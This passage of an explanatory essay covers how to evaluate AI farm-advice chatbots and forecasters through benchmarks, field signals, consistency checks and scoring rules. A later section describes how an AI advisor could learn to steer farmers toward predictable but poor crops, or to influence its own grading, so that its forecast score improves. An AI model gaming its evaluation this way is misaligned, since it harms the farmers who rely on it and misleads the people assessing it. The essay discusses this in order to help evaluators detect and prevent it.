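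Rosenzweig and Udry recommend measuring how the effect depends on the weather, then weighting it by how often each kind of weather occurs. Cole and colleagues do this for Ama Krushi, which they estimate raised profits by about $30 per farmer in areas with excess rain. Such rain affected 21% of the service's users across the state in 2021, but only 6% of farmers in an average year. If the service helped nobody else, it was worth $6.30 per user in 2021 and would be worth $1.80 in a typical year, against a cost of $0.76 per user in 2021. The weighting corrects for an unusual year, but the $30 estimate comes from one storm and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple estimates.

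### Changed decisions as a measure of value

An evaluator could instead look at what farmers do differently after getting a forecast. Aitken and colleagues argue for this in propositions 3 to 6 of their paper on the monsoon forecasts.

Proposition 3 is that a trial in a single season can't measure a forecast's expected value, however many farmers take part. Its example is a forecast that gives an 80% chance of a regional flood. Suppose a farmer can move stored grain for $20, which saves $100 if the flood comes. Moving it is worth 0.8 × 100 − 20 = $60 on average. But a trial that season will show a gain of $80 if the flood comes or a loss of $20 if it doesn't, and adding farmers makes that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to $60.

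Proposition 4 is that a good forecast can lower a farmer's expected income. In the paper's example, drought comes one year in ten. An uninsured farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, while an insured farmer earns 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. The farmer's wellbeing, or utility, is the square root of income, so going from 0 to 25 matters as much as going from 25 to 100. Without a forecast, the farmer is better off uninsured, with an average income of 90 and an average utility of 9.

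Suppose an accurate forecast rules out drought in 80% of years and gives a 50% chance of it in the other 20%. The farmer insures only in the years with a warning. Average income falls to 89.7, but average utility rises to 9.3, which is equivalent to raising a guaranteed income from 81 to about 86.5. A trial that measured only income would show no effect in most years and a small loss in the long run, even though the farmer is right to want the forecast.

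Proposition 5 can be used to avoid this problem. If farmers have correct probabilities and choose what is best for them, they will change a decision only when the new choice is better in expectation. So, on average, the number who change a decision after one forecast is no higher than the number who benefit from the forecasts in the long run. It may be lower, because some farmers will find the forecasts useful only in other years.

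Proposition 6 is that decisions are easier to measure than their results. A forecast can affect the harvest only by changing what farmers do, and pests, prices and luck then add noise. The Odisha trial fits this, since it detected changes in farming practices but did not establish whether profits had risen. However, the proposition assumes that researchers observe every relevant decision perfectly, and a survey may miss some.

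The argument depends heavily on farmers having the right probabilities. Aitken and colleagues assume that the forecasts are calibrated, that they include everything farmers think the forecaster already knows, and that farmers understand them correctly. To see what happens when forecasts aren't calibrated, suppose a worthless service issues the same drought warnings at random, in 20% of years, and the farmer believes them. The true chance of drought is still 10% every year.

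| | Years with insurance | Average income | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0% | 90 | 9.0 |
| Accurate forecast | 20% | 89.7 | 9.3 |
| Worthless forecast that the farmer trusts | 20% | 86.9 | 8.9 |

The accurate forecast helps the farmer and the worthless one does harm, but both change the farmer's decision in one year out of five. They would therefore score the same in a trial that counted only changed decisions.

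This doesn't refute the propositions, but it means changed decisions are evidence of value only when someone has already checked the forecasts. Aitken and colleagues checked their own system's calibration on past seasons. It is less certain whether farmers understood the messages. The team used focus groups to help design them, and acknowledges that people's understanding of probabilities varies with wording and context. A farmer who treats a 70% chance of rain as a certainty may sow too much too early, and a trial would also count that as a changed decision.

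Evaluators should therefore test understanding directly, for example by asking farmers how many of ten such forecasts they expect to come true. They can also check whether farmers respond more strongly to a 70% chance than to a 40% chance. The Nigerian trial will measure how well farmers understand risk, so it may show whether those who change their fertiliser spending have understood the chatbot. Severe crop loss is also worth recording, because it reflects some of the risk that average profit leaves out. However, one season of crop-loss data has the same limits as one season of yield data.

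Changed decisions are weaker evidence of competence when a chatbot only tells farmers what to do, because it may not state any probabilities to check. If farmers start using zinc because a chatbot recommended it, this shows the chatbot is persuasive, but bad advice can be persuasive too. The Kenyan trial will count adoption of "good agricultural practices", which is a useful measure only if other evidence, such as field trials, shows that those practices work on farms like these.

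## Evidence that arrives before the harvest

A trial on farms takes at least one season, but some checks take only days or weeks. An evaluator can give the chatbot an exam, ask agronomists to mark its advice, count the seedlings in a field where the farmer followed that advice, score its forecasts of next week's rain, or look for contradictions in its answers. These checks don't measure the effect of the advice on the harvest, so their value depends on how closely their results are linked to that effect.

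### Knowledge tests and expert ratings

AI-AgriBench, a test from a consortium led by the University of Illinois, has 416 questions on subjects such as weeds, irrigation and crop nutrition. Its developers used a language model to write over 84,000 questions and answers from more than 400,000 documents, many of them from American university extension services. After automatic filtering, 23 farming experts reviewed 951 of these, and the developers kept the 416 that every reviewer rated good. Three language models compare each chatbot's reply with the approved answer and score it from 0 to 100 for accuracy, relevance, completeness and conciseness.

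In the current version, 0.5, several systems score above 95% for accuracy and more than half score above 90%. Scores were similar on 146 questions based on documents published after September 2024, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the high scores.

Marks this high make it hard to rank the best systems. Suppose any good chatbot answers 400 of the 416 questions correctly, and the other 16 are hard. One chatbot gets 12 of the hard ones right and another gets 4, so they score 99% and 97%. If half of a farmer's questions are as hard as those 16, the first chatbot will be right about 88% of the time and the second about 63%.

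The test may also leave out the harder questions. Version 0.5 doesn't cover the choice of seed or products, or any decision that depends on data from the farm. Keeping only unanimously approved questions also removed at least 85 that one expert rated "good" and another rated "not good". Some of these were probably badly written, but others may have been questions on which competent advisors disagree.

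Collis and colleagues had a similar problem with a set of 114 questions, some based on the nearly 29,000 that users of their five services had asked. Agronomists in Kenya and India wrote reference answers and rated several language models' replies on qualities such as factual correctness and how easily a farmer could act on them. They rated all the models very highly, with no statistically significant differences between them. Collis and colleagues found it hard to write a question that wasn't trivial but still had one right answer for every farm. The right amount of fertiliser, for instance, depends on what grew in the plot before, how much the farmer has already applied and what they can afford.

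A harder exam can separate the models. *AgriEval* (2025) has 14,697 multiple-choice questions, mostly from Chinese university exams. The best of 51 models, Qwen-Plus, scored 63%, while models with fewer than 7 billion parameters averaged 34%. All of these models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. Rankings can also depend on the subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 8 points below Qwen-Plus overall but beat it on numerical questions, 67% to 54%. A farmer who wants help calculating fertiliser rates should probably give more weight to the numerical score.

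Penn State University's extension service ran a much smaller test and was less impressed. In its *Should I Trust AI for Farm Decisions?* (2026), the educator Leah Fronk describes asking eight AI systems ten questions about growing cucumbers and comparing the answers with her own recommendations. Some answers were incomplete, and some were potentially harmful in local conditions. According to Vegetable Growers News' *AI takes root* (2026), the free version of Gemini was among the best, and the free versions of ChatGPT and Copilot ranked lower. Fronk and her colleague Jim Ladlee concluded that the tools weren't yet reliable enough for choosing pesticides or their application rates.

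This doesn't contradict the high marks on AI-AgriBench, which excludes product choice. Ten questions are too few to rank the systems. If one system is right 80% of the time and another 60%, the worse one will still match or beat the better one on a ten-question test 22% of the time. Fronk calls the analysis informal, and the article also promotes Penn State's own chatbot.

### Mistakes that examiners share

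Experts can't catch mistakes they would make themselves. AI-AgriBench defines accuracy largely as agreement with expert consensus. If the experts are wrong about one question in ten, a chatbot that always repeats their view will score 100%, and one that is always right will score 90%.

For example, the national nitrogen guidelines were badly wrong for some of the six English wheat fields mentioned by Wang and colleagues. An examiner who marked by the guidelines would have given full marks to a chatbot that repeated them. Adding examiners helps little if they all learned from the same guidelines, and chatbots have often been trained on those guidelines too, so only field results can reveal an error that they all share.

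Using language models as judges creates another difficulty. Collis and colleagues found that a judge model's average ratings were generally close to the agronomists', but the correlations were only low to medium. They conclude that such judges are good enough for a broad assessment but not for detecting small differences between models.

A written exam also tests only part of a service that farmers use by voice. In one of the Hindi services, the software mistranscribed a farmer's word for "mushroom" and then translated it as "mosquitoes". Translation software also confused some spellings of the word for paddy rice with the word for money. The language model might have answered the original question correctly. An evaluator should therefore ask the service some questions aloud in the local language, as a farmer would.

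Farmers can report some failures that agronomists miss. In a survey of more than 800 users of the five services, a third said the information wasn't easy to understand. Half of those who hadn't applied the advice said they couldn't get or afford the inputs. Satisfaction was high overall, but a farmer who likes an answer in June doesn't yet know how it will affect the harvest.

Exams and ratings are therefore most useful for rejecting advisors. A chatbot that confuses common diseases or recommends a banned pesticide isn't worth a field trial, but one that scores 96% may still give poor advice about a particular field.

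### Early signs in the field

Some effects of advice are visible long before harvest. A farmer can count the seedlings that have emerged within a few weeks of sowing. A probe shows whether the soil is moist at the depth of the seed, and traps or leaf counts show whether a spray has reduced the pests. When the sky is clear, satellites can measure the crop's greenness every few days.

These measures can need much less data than yield does, because weather and luck have had less time to affect them. Suppose advice on sowing depth adds 20 seedlings per square metre and 0.1 t/ha of grain, and the difference between neighbouring strips has a standard deviation of 30 seedlings per square metre and 0.4 t/ha. An evaluator would need about 18 pairs of strips to detect the extra seedlings and about 126 to detect the extra grain, with 80% power in a two-sided 5% test.

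An early measure can replace yield only if the advice affects yield through that measure and in no other way. In general,

Effect on yield = (effect on the early measure × yield gained per unit of that measure) + effect by any other route

The last term has to be zero. The evaluator also needs to know the yield gained per unit, which can vary. Forty extra seedlings per square metre may add a lot of yield to a thin crop of wheat and very little to a thick one, where the plants compete for light and water.

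Advice to sow a week later fails the condition. The soil may be moister and more seedlings may emerge, but the crop has a week less to grow before the rains end, which a seedling count doesn't measure. Pest counts can mislead in a similar way. A spray that kills most of the aphids in a field may also kill the ladybirds that eat them, and the aphids may return in greater numbers after the count.

Nitrogen can make a crop greener without increasing the farmer's profit. Suppose an advisor recommends that a wheat grower apply 40 kg/ha more nitrogen than usual. In May, a satellite index of greenness is 0.84 in the field and 0.80 in a strip that received the usual rate. In records from other farms, each extra 0.01 on the index is associated with an extra 0.1 t/ha of grain, so the evaluator predicts a gain of 0.4 t/ha. The actual gain is 0.1 t/ha. The table uses the AHDB prices from the earlier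 wheat example.

| Per hectare | Predicted from greenness | At harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Extra grain | 0.4 t | 0.1 t |
| Value of the grain | £56 | £14 |
| Cost of the nitrogen | £28 | £28 |
| Change in profit | +£28 | −£14 |

The prediction failed because greener fields on other farms tend to have better soil and healthier plants, which also raise yield. Extra nitrogen darkens the leaves without providing either. It can also make wheat grow tall and fall over before harvest, which reduces yield but doesn't show in how green the field is in May. To avoid crediting nitrogen with the effects of better soil and healthier plants, the evaluator would need trials in which researchers varied the nitrogen and recorded both greenness and yield.

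Early measures are better evidence that advice has failed than that it has worked. If advice on sowing depth can work only by getting more seedlings to emerge, and no more emerge, the advice won't have raised the yield. Whether the farmer changed a decision can be checked even earlier and is useful in the same way.

### Forecasts for the coming week

An advisor who forecasts the season can usually be asked about next week as well. The calibrated advisor who says 70% or 30% needs about 130 forecasts to show they beat climatology. Weekly forecasts for five distant districts over a 20-week rainy season would provide 100 a year, so two seasons might be enough if the results were close to independent.

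Skill at forecasting a week ahead may be a poor guide to skill at forecasting a season ahead, though. Next week's rain depends mostly on weather systems that already exist, while the season's total depends more on slow influences such as sea temperatures. Most of the AI monsoon models lost their skill after about two weeks. Language models' skill also varies by subject. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that the models' forecasting ability changed sharply with the type of question and its framing.

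Suppose that, across many advisors, skill at forecasting a week ahead has a correlation of 0.3 with skill at forecasting a season ahead. Knowing an advisor's weekly skill exactly would then reduce the typical error in an estimate of their seasonal skill by only 5%. With a correlation of 0.8, it would reduce the error by 40%. Nobody seems to know the correlation for farm advisors. For weather models, an evaluator could estimate it by running hindcasts at both ranges.

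The weekly forecast may not be the advisor's own. Collis and colleagues describe how one of their services would answer a Kenyan farmer who asks when to plant beans. The software gets a weather forecast from an outside provider, and the language model combines it with a planting calendar. Scoring the rain forecast would test the provider but not how the language model uses the forecast, which the farmer also depends on.

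A poor record on one-week forecasts is probably more informative than a good one. If it rains only 60% of the time when an advisor gives a 90% chance of rain in the coming week, there is little reason to trust the advisor's 90% forecast for an event three months away.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

An evaluator can find some errors without waiting for any outcome. Suppose a chatbot gives a 60% chance that the rains will begin after 25 June and, in a separate conversation, a 55% chance that they will begin on or before that date. The true chances must add up to 100%, but these add up to 115%, so at least one of the forecasts is too high by 7.5 percentage points or more.

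A gambler could exploit this by selling the chatbot two tickets at its own prices. One costs 60 rupees and pays 100 if the rains are late, and the other costs 55 and pays 100 if they aren't. The gambler collects 115 rupees and pays out 100 whatever happens. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used the largest guaranteed profit to measure incoherence in language models' forecasts about stock returns. Adding irrelevant details to the questions could increase that profit about tenfold. An evaluator could test a farm chatbot the same way, for example by mentioning the colour of the farmer's tractor.

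Contradictory forecasts are also less accurate than they could be, whatever happens. Changing the chatbot's forecasts to 52.5% and 47.5% would lower their combined squared error by 0.011 whether or not the rains are late. But the combined error started at 0.46 or 0.56, depending on the outcome, so nearly all of it would remain. Removing the contradiction adds no information about the season.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether more consistent models are also more accurate. They put sets of logically related questions to eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and measured how badly the answers broke ten rules of probability. They compared these violations with the models' Brier scores on questions from prediction markets and news articles, all about events that happened after the models' training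 data ended. The table shows some of the correlations, with violations measured by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the answers. A higher correlation means the check was better at identifying inaccurate forecasters.

| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
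| The chance of both A and B fits the separate chances of A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Chance of A + chance of not A = 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check in the top row is easy to adapt to farming. If a chatbot gives a 60% chance that the rains will be late, and an 80% chance that a late-sown strip will yield more if they are, it should give a 48% chance that both will happen.

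The correlation of 0.92 probably overstates how well this check would work elsewhere, because it is the highest of many correlations from a small group of models. Better models also tend to do better on every kind of test. Error rates on a general university-level exam correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the ten checks combined. With a different measure of inconsistency, the combined checks had higher correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66.

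Newer systems may need subtler checks. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, reports that the leading systems rarely break the simplest rules outright. Its example is a forecaster who gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These figures are logically possible, but they imply about an 88% chance that any such invasion would include Austria. FutureSearch had a model review each system's forecasts and adjust such implausible combinations. Across nine systems forecasting 1,430 questions, the size of the adjustments had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the systems' Brier scores.

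That correlation is impressive, but with only nine systems the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. A system will also need fewer adjustments if its estimates of what is plausible match the reviewing model's, so the measure may partly reflect agreement with the reviewing model, which is itself a good forecaster.

Recent models still make contradictory forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found contradictions in forecasts from GPT-5.1 and tried several ways of removing them. Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts made them fully consistent but worsened the Brier score by 4%. Training a small model to reconcile them, using the reasoning behind each forecast, reduced the inconsistencies by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9%. Averaging ten runs of the same question improved the score by almost 7%,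 and a farmer could do that without special software.

Consistency alone is weak evidence of competence. Advisor C, who gave a 40% chance of late rains every year, could pass every check and still know nothing about the coming season. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, but this didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its performance on other checks. None of these studies used questions about farming, so the correlations may differ for a farm advisor. A large contradiction is still a good reason to distrust the probabilities involved.

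Advisors who give no probabilities can contradict themselves too. GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, a test of chatbots on weed management, found that they often gave different answers when a tester repeated a question. An evaluator can also change one fact and see whether the advice moves in the right direction. If a chatbot recommends more nitrogen for a field when the evaluator raises the figure for nitrogen in the soil, something is probably wrong.

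### Comparing the checks

It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks and drop any advisor who clearly fails them before paying for a field trial. The delays and costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Check | Delay | Cost | Failure it detects | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated and related questions | Hours | Very low | Contradictions and answers that depend on wording | Advice that is consistent but wrong |
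| Knowledge test | Hours to days | Low if the questions already exist | Ignorance of standard facts | Bad decisions for a particular farm, and errors in the approved answers |
| Expert rating | Days to weeks | Several days of agronomists' time | Dangerous or impractical advice | Mistakes that the experts share |
| Farmer survey | Weeks | Moderate | Advice that farmers can't understand or afford | Advice that farmers like but that lowers their profit |
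| Short-range forecasts | A week for each, and perhaps two seasons for a verdict | Low | Overconfidence and poor use of current weather data | Lack of skill at longer range |
| Soil moisture and seedling counts | Days to a few weeks | A few hours' work and a comparison strip | Sowing advice that leads to a thin crop | Later costs, such as a shorter growing season |
| Pest counts | Days to weeks | Repeated visits to the field | Treatments that don't kill the pest | Treatments that cost more than they save, and pests that return |
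| Satellite greenness | Weeks | Low, plus a comparison strip | Weak or failing crops | Nitrogen that greens the crop but doesn't pay |

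## When the advisor can shape its own record

A good record is weaker evidence of competence when the advisor has influenced what goes into it. A record can also mislead without any dishonesty, because the evaluator may have picked the luckiest of many advisors, or a farmer may have made a forecast look right or wrong by acting on the advice.

### The best of a hundred

Suppose 100 advisors each toss a coin every year to forecast whether the rains will be late. After five years, about three of them on average (100 ÷ 2⁵ ≈ 3.1) will have been right every time, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will. A farmer who hears only about an advisor with a perfect record could easily mistake luck for skill, because any one guesser has only a 3% chance of achieving it.

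The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of candidates. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 100 guessers to 5%, each has to pass a test at the 0.05% level, which takes 11 correct forecasts in a row instead of five. With e-values, the evaluator multiplies the threshold of 20 by the number of candidates. Advisor B's total of 22 after five seasons was enough for an evaluator who had chosen B beforehand, but an evaluator who chose B as the best of 100 would need a total of 2,000.

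Even if the winner passes the stricter test, the farmer can't work out how likely the winner is to be skilled without knowing how common skill is. Suppose 10 of the 100 advisors are right 80% of the time and the other 90 guess. After five years, about 3.3 skilled advisors and 2.8 guessers will have perfect records. An advisor with a perfect record then has a 54% chance of being skilled, and the farmer should expect about 66% of their future calls to be right. If only one advisor in 100 is skilled, these figures fall to 10% and 53%.

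A fresh test is often more practical. The evaluator can spend another five seasons following the three advisors with perfect records, and correct for only three candidates instead of 100. If all three are guessing, the chance that at least one of them gets the next five right is 9%.

Counting the candidates is harder when most of them are hidden. A developer might try 100 sets of instructions for a chatbot on 20 past seasons and publish only the best result. Even if every version guesses independently, the best has an 88% chance of getting at least 15 seasons right, compared with 2% for a single guesser. The buyer should ask how many versions the developer tried and how the chosen one did on seasons that weren't used to select it. Versions built on the same language model often make the same mistakes, so dividing the significance threshold by 100 may be too strict, but it is a safer starting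 point than ignoring the other 99 versions.

### Forecasts missing from the record

A single advisor can also produce perfect records by luck. Suppose a service tells half of 3,200 farmers that the rains will be late and the other half that they won't. The next year it does the same with the 1,600 who got the correct forecast, and so on. After five years, 100 farmers have received five correct forecasts in a row, and even those who kept a careful log of the forecasts would find no mistakes.

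A chatbot could have a similar effect by accident if it gives different answers to different farmers, because those who got the right answer are more likely to recommend it. The record therefore has to include every forecast to every user, or a random sample that the evaluator draws.

Leaving out even a few misses raises an advisor's hit rate substantially. An advisor who guesses 20 times will typically have ten hits and ten misses. Leaving five of those misses off the record raises the hit rate from 50% to 67%. An advisor can also avoid misses by answering only in easy years. The evaluator can score each refusal as if the advisor had repeated the baseline forecast, so that refusing earns no credit.

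### When the forecast decides what gets planted

Even a complete record can mislead if the farmer always follows the advice. Suppose a farmer is choosing between two varieties. Variety A would succeed with probability 0.6 and variety B with probability 0.05. The advisor knows these probabilities, and the farmer plants whichever variety the advisor rates higher.

| | Honest advisor | Dishonest advisor |
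|---|---|---|
| Stated chance that A succeeds | 60% | 0% |
| Stated chance that B succeeds | 5% | 5% |
| Variety planted | A | B |
| True chance of a good crop | 60% | 5% |
| Expected Brier penalty | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |

Calling A hopeless cuts the advisor's expected penalty by 80% and almost guarantees that the crop will fail. The record doesn't show this. The forecasts for B are perfectly calibrated, and the false forecasts for A are never tested because nobody grows it. A proper score rewards honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect which outcome the evaluator sees.

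An advisor can still gain by lying when its skill is measured against a baseline. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of an investor choosing between solar and wind power. The baseline forecast gives solar a 67% chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 33%. If the expert reports this honestly, the investor chooses wind, and the expert scores no better than the baseline because their forecasts for wind are the same. If the expert reports solar honestly but claims that wind has no chance, the investor chooses solar, and the expert can expect to beat the baseline by (0.67 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.11 on the Brier score.

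An AI advisor could learn to steer farmers like this without anyone intending it. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated simple learning programs that forecast which of two urns was the better choice and adjusted their forecasts to raise their scores. When the decision-maker always chose the urn with the better forecast, the programs learned to manipulate the choice, although the decisions were often surprisingly good. When the decision-maker chose partly at random and adjusted the scores for that randomness, the programs quickly learned to forecast accurately. A chatbot might also learn to manipulate farmers' choices if its developer trains it on how well its forecasts match the results of the advice they followed.

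### Trying every option

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, show that honesty can again be the best policy if the farmer gives every option some chance of being chosen. The evaluator then divides the score by that chance:

Weighted penalty = Brier penalty for the planted variety ÷ probability of planting it

Suppose the farmer plants the recommended variety with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An honest advisor's expected penalty is

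0.9 × (0.24 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0475 ÷ 0.1) = 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875

The planting probabilities cancel, so the advisor can't gain by changing them. If the advisor calls A hopeless, the expected penalty for A now rises from 0.24 to 0.6, and the total rises to 0.6475, whichever variety the farmer favours.

One drawback is that the farmer sometimes has to plant the worse variety. Doing so less often adds noise, which is the other drawback. The next table assumes an honest advisor and one result a year.

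| Chance of planting B | Chance of a good crop | Standard deviation of the yearly penalty | Years until the average has a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.5% | 0.36 | 13 |
| 10% | 54.5% | 0.63 | 40 |
| 1% | 59.5% | 2.01 | 406 |

If the farmer always planted A and used the ordinary Brier score, the standard deviation would be only 0.10. The weighting adds noise because a rare result represents all the years when the farmer didn't plant B. If the farmer had a 1% chance of planting B, a single success with B would add a penalty of 90 to an honest advisor's record. The method is therefore almost useless for judging an advisor from one farm's yearly results.

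For many farming decisions, the farmer can try both options at once, for example by sowing most of the field with the recommended variety and a strip with the other one. Both forecasts then get a result every year, so the evaluator can add up their Brier penalties without weighting them. If the strip takes up 5% of the field, the farmer gives up only 5% of the difference between the two varieties. The same approach works for nitrogen rates and sowing dates, but not for decisions such as whether to dig a well. For those, a service with thousands of users could ask for volunteers and randomly assign a few of them to the option it didn't recommend.

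### Paying for results

Paying an advisor a share of what the crop earns can also stop them from recommending a bad but predictable crop. On average, a fixed share of the harvest would pay twelve times as much for A as for B (0.6 ÷ 0.05). This gives the advisor a reason to recommend A, but not to state its chance of success honestly.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that the farmer can encourage both by selling the advisor shares in the crop at rising prices. For example, an advisor who states a probability p could buy 2p shares for a total price of p², with each share paying 1 if the crop succeeds. If the true probability is q, the advisor's expected profit is

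2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

The advisor earns the most on average, q², by stating p = q. That is 0.36 for A and 0.0025 for B, so the advisor also wants the farmer to plant A. The profit equals the outcome (1 or 0) minus the Brier penalty, so an evaluator who isn't paying anyone can use the same formula as a score, giving the advisor one point for each good crop and subtracting the penalty.

This removes the reason to steer the farmer towards B, but the advisor still has no reason to be accurate about the variety that the farmer doesn't plant. The score is noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.59 a year for an honest advisor who recommends A. It also rewards advisors whose clients have good land, so it is suitable only for comparing advisors on the same farms.

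Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that schemes which always reward the best recommendation can give the advisor a strict incentive to be honest only about its expected value, and not about other things, such as the chance of a very poor harvest. Rewarding accuracy about that chance would again favour crops with predictable results. The reward must also depend on the recommendation's value to the farmer. Paying the advisor a share of the grain would reward the maize plan that raised the average yield by 7% but left a family hungry in dry years.

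*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making advisors compete. Each advisor is scored relative to the others, and the farmer follows the most optimistic forecast. If one advisor honestly gives variety A a 60% chance and another gives it no chance, the farmer plants A and the second advisor does worse by 0.36 on average. An advisor gains nothing by steering the farmer towards a predictable crop, because that makes forecasting easier for both advisors. The farmer needs at least two advisors who don't cooperate, however, and a single advisor who is too optimistic about a bad variety can still get it planted, although that advisor's score will suffer.

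### Advisors with something to sell

Some advisors care about the farmer's decision for reasons unrelated to their score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, suggests adjusting the advisor's pay to cancel out what they gain from the decision. The method assumes the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast, so it suits forecasts of rain but not forecasts of how a crop variety will do.

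The drought-tolerant seed is worth buying when the chance of the rains failing is above 20%. Suppose a seed dealer earns a 300-rupee commission on it, and the farmer pays the dealer 1,000 rupees for a forecast, minus 1,000 times the Brier penalty. If the dealer believes the chance is 10%, an honest forecast earns 910 rupees on average. Saying just over 20% earns about 900, plus the commission, for a total of 1,200. If the farmer deducts 300 rupees from the payment whenever they buy the seed, exaggerating earns about 900 in total, which is less than the honest forecast earns.

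The farmer has to know the size of the commission, and even a small mistake can matter. If the farmer deducts 290 rupees instead of 300, any dealer who believes the chance is between 10% and 20% still gains by exaggerating, which could cost the farmer up to 500 rupees a year on average. Making the payment for accuracy four times as large would narrow the range to 15–20% and halve the maximum loss, but few farmers could afford it. Boutilier notes that hiding the threshold for buying would reduce the temptation to exaggerate without removing it. Finding an advisor with little or nothing to gain from the decision is probably better than setting up an elaborate payment scheme.

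An advisor also shouldn't influence how the outcome is measured. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, argues that advice should be free to affect the decision, but not the answer used to score that advice. For instance, a chatbot that tells a farmer to spray shouldn't also decide from the farmer's photos whether the spray worked. Della Penna shows that higher pay for accuracy can outweigh an advisor's interest in the decision, but not the advantage of influencing the grader. The evaluator should therefore measure the outcome by weighing the grain or using an independent inspection wherever possible.

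### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A good pest warning can look wrong afterwards because the farmer sprayed in response and prevented the damage. Suppose aphids have an 80% chance of damaging an unsprayed crop and a 10% chance of damaging a sprayed one. The farmer sprays whenever the advisor puts the chance of damage at 30% or more. The table shows what happens if the advisor gives a single probability.

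| Stated chance of damage | Farmer's response | True chance of damage | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Sprays | 10% | 0.58 |
| 30% | Sprays | 10% | 0.13 |
| 10% | Doesn't spray | 80% | 0.65 |

No single probability can be right here, because any forecast high enough to make the farmer spray is too high and any lower one is too low. An advisor scores best by saying 30%, which is just high enough to make the farmer spray but doesn't match the risk either with or without spraying.

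The advisor can solve this by stating a separate probability for each action the farmer might take. It could say, "If you don't spray by 10 June, there is an 80% chance that aphids will damage more than a tenth of the plants by 30 June. If you do, the chance is 10%." The log should include whether and when the farmer sprayed, and the evaluator should score only the forecast for what the farmer did.

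But if the farmer always sprays, the 80% forecast is never tested, so the advisor can exaggerate it without being penalized. The advisor has a reason to do so, because its expected penalty is 0.09 if the farmer sprays and 0.16 if not. Leaving a strip unsprayed would test the 80% forecast, although aphids can move between strips and spray can drift.

Comparing farmers who sprayed with farmers who didn't would bring back selection bias, because those who ignored the warning may have checked their plants and found few aphids. The advisor's 80% estimate would then look too high, even if it was right for the average farm. The evaluator should choose at random which fields or strips to leave unsprayed.

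A price forecast can turn out wrong because farmers act on it. If a chatbot tells hundreds of thousands of farmers that onions will be expensive, many of them may plant onions and push the price down. A trial on one farmer's strip can't test such a forecast. The advisor would have to forecast the price for a given planted area, and the evaluator would have to compare results across several seasons or separate markets.

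### Passing a test without knowing anything

Suppose forecasts affect the weather, so that it rains only on days when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%. Any forecaster who follows a fixed rule will then be badly calibrated. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can avoid this by choosing forecasts partly at random. In the long run, the stated probabilities will match the observed frequencies whatever the weather does, even if the forecaster knows nothing about it.

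One way to do this uses only the forecaster's past errors. Suppose it has rained after more than 40% of the 40% forecasts, but after fewer than 50% of the 50% forecasts. The forecaster picks one of these two probabilities at random. If it rains, picking 40% increases the error at 40%, while picking 50% reduces the error at 50%. If it stays dry, the opposite happens. With the right odds of picking each, these changes cancel out on average whether or not it rains, so neither error keeps growing. The forecaster can always find two neighbouring probabilities like this, or one with no error, because a forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low.

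Calibration therefore doesn't prove knowledge, even when the weather is unpredictable and the record is very long. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating* (2023), conclude that evaluators should test expertise with the Brier score, which also accounts for resolution. Advisor C, who said 40% every year, would pass a calibration test but show no skill on the Brier score.

The theorem is about the long run, so it is a bigger concern for long records than for short ones. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) show in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the calibration error such methods can guarantee generally shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts. Ignoring the constant, that is about 0.32 after ten forecasts and 0.01 after 10,000. An ignorant advisor can't guarantee good calibration over ten seasons on one farm, but one that issues daily rain forecasts could within a few years.

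Forecasts like these aren't necessarily harmful. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that someone who acts on calibrated forecasts will have no reason in the long run to wish they had interpreted the stated probabilities differently. But a farmer could do much better with an advisor who knew which years would be wet.

### Tests that an ignorant advisor can pass

Replacing calibration with a more sophisticated test doesn't necessarily help. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that an ignorant advisor can pass any fixed-length test that has a high chance (say, at least 95%) of passing an advisor who knows the true probabilities, whatever those probabilities are.

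The argument treats the test as a game between the advisor and nature. An advisor who knew nature's probabilities could pass 95% of the time by stating them. The minimax theorem then implies that the advisor can choose forecasts at random in a way that passes at least 95% of the time against every sequence of outcomes. Unlike Foster and Vohra's result, this one applies to a test of only ten seasons.

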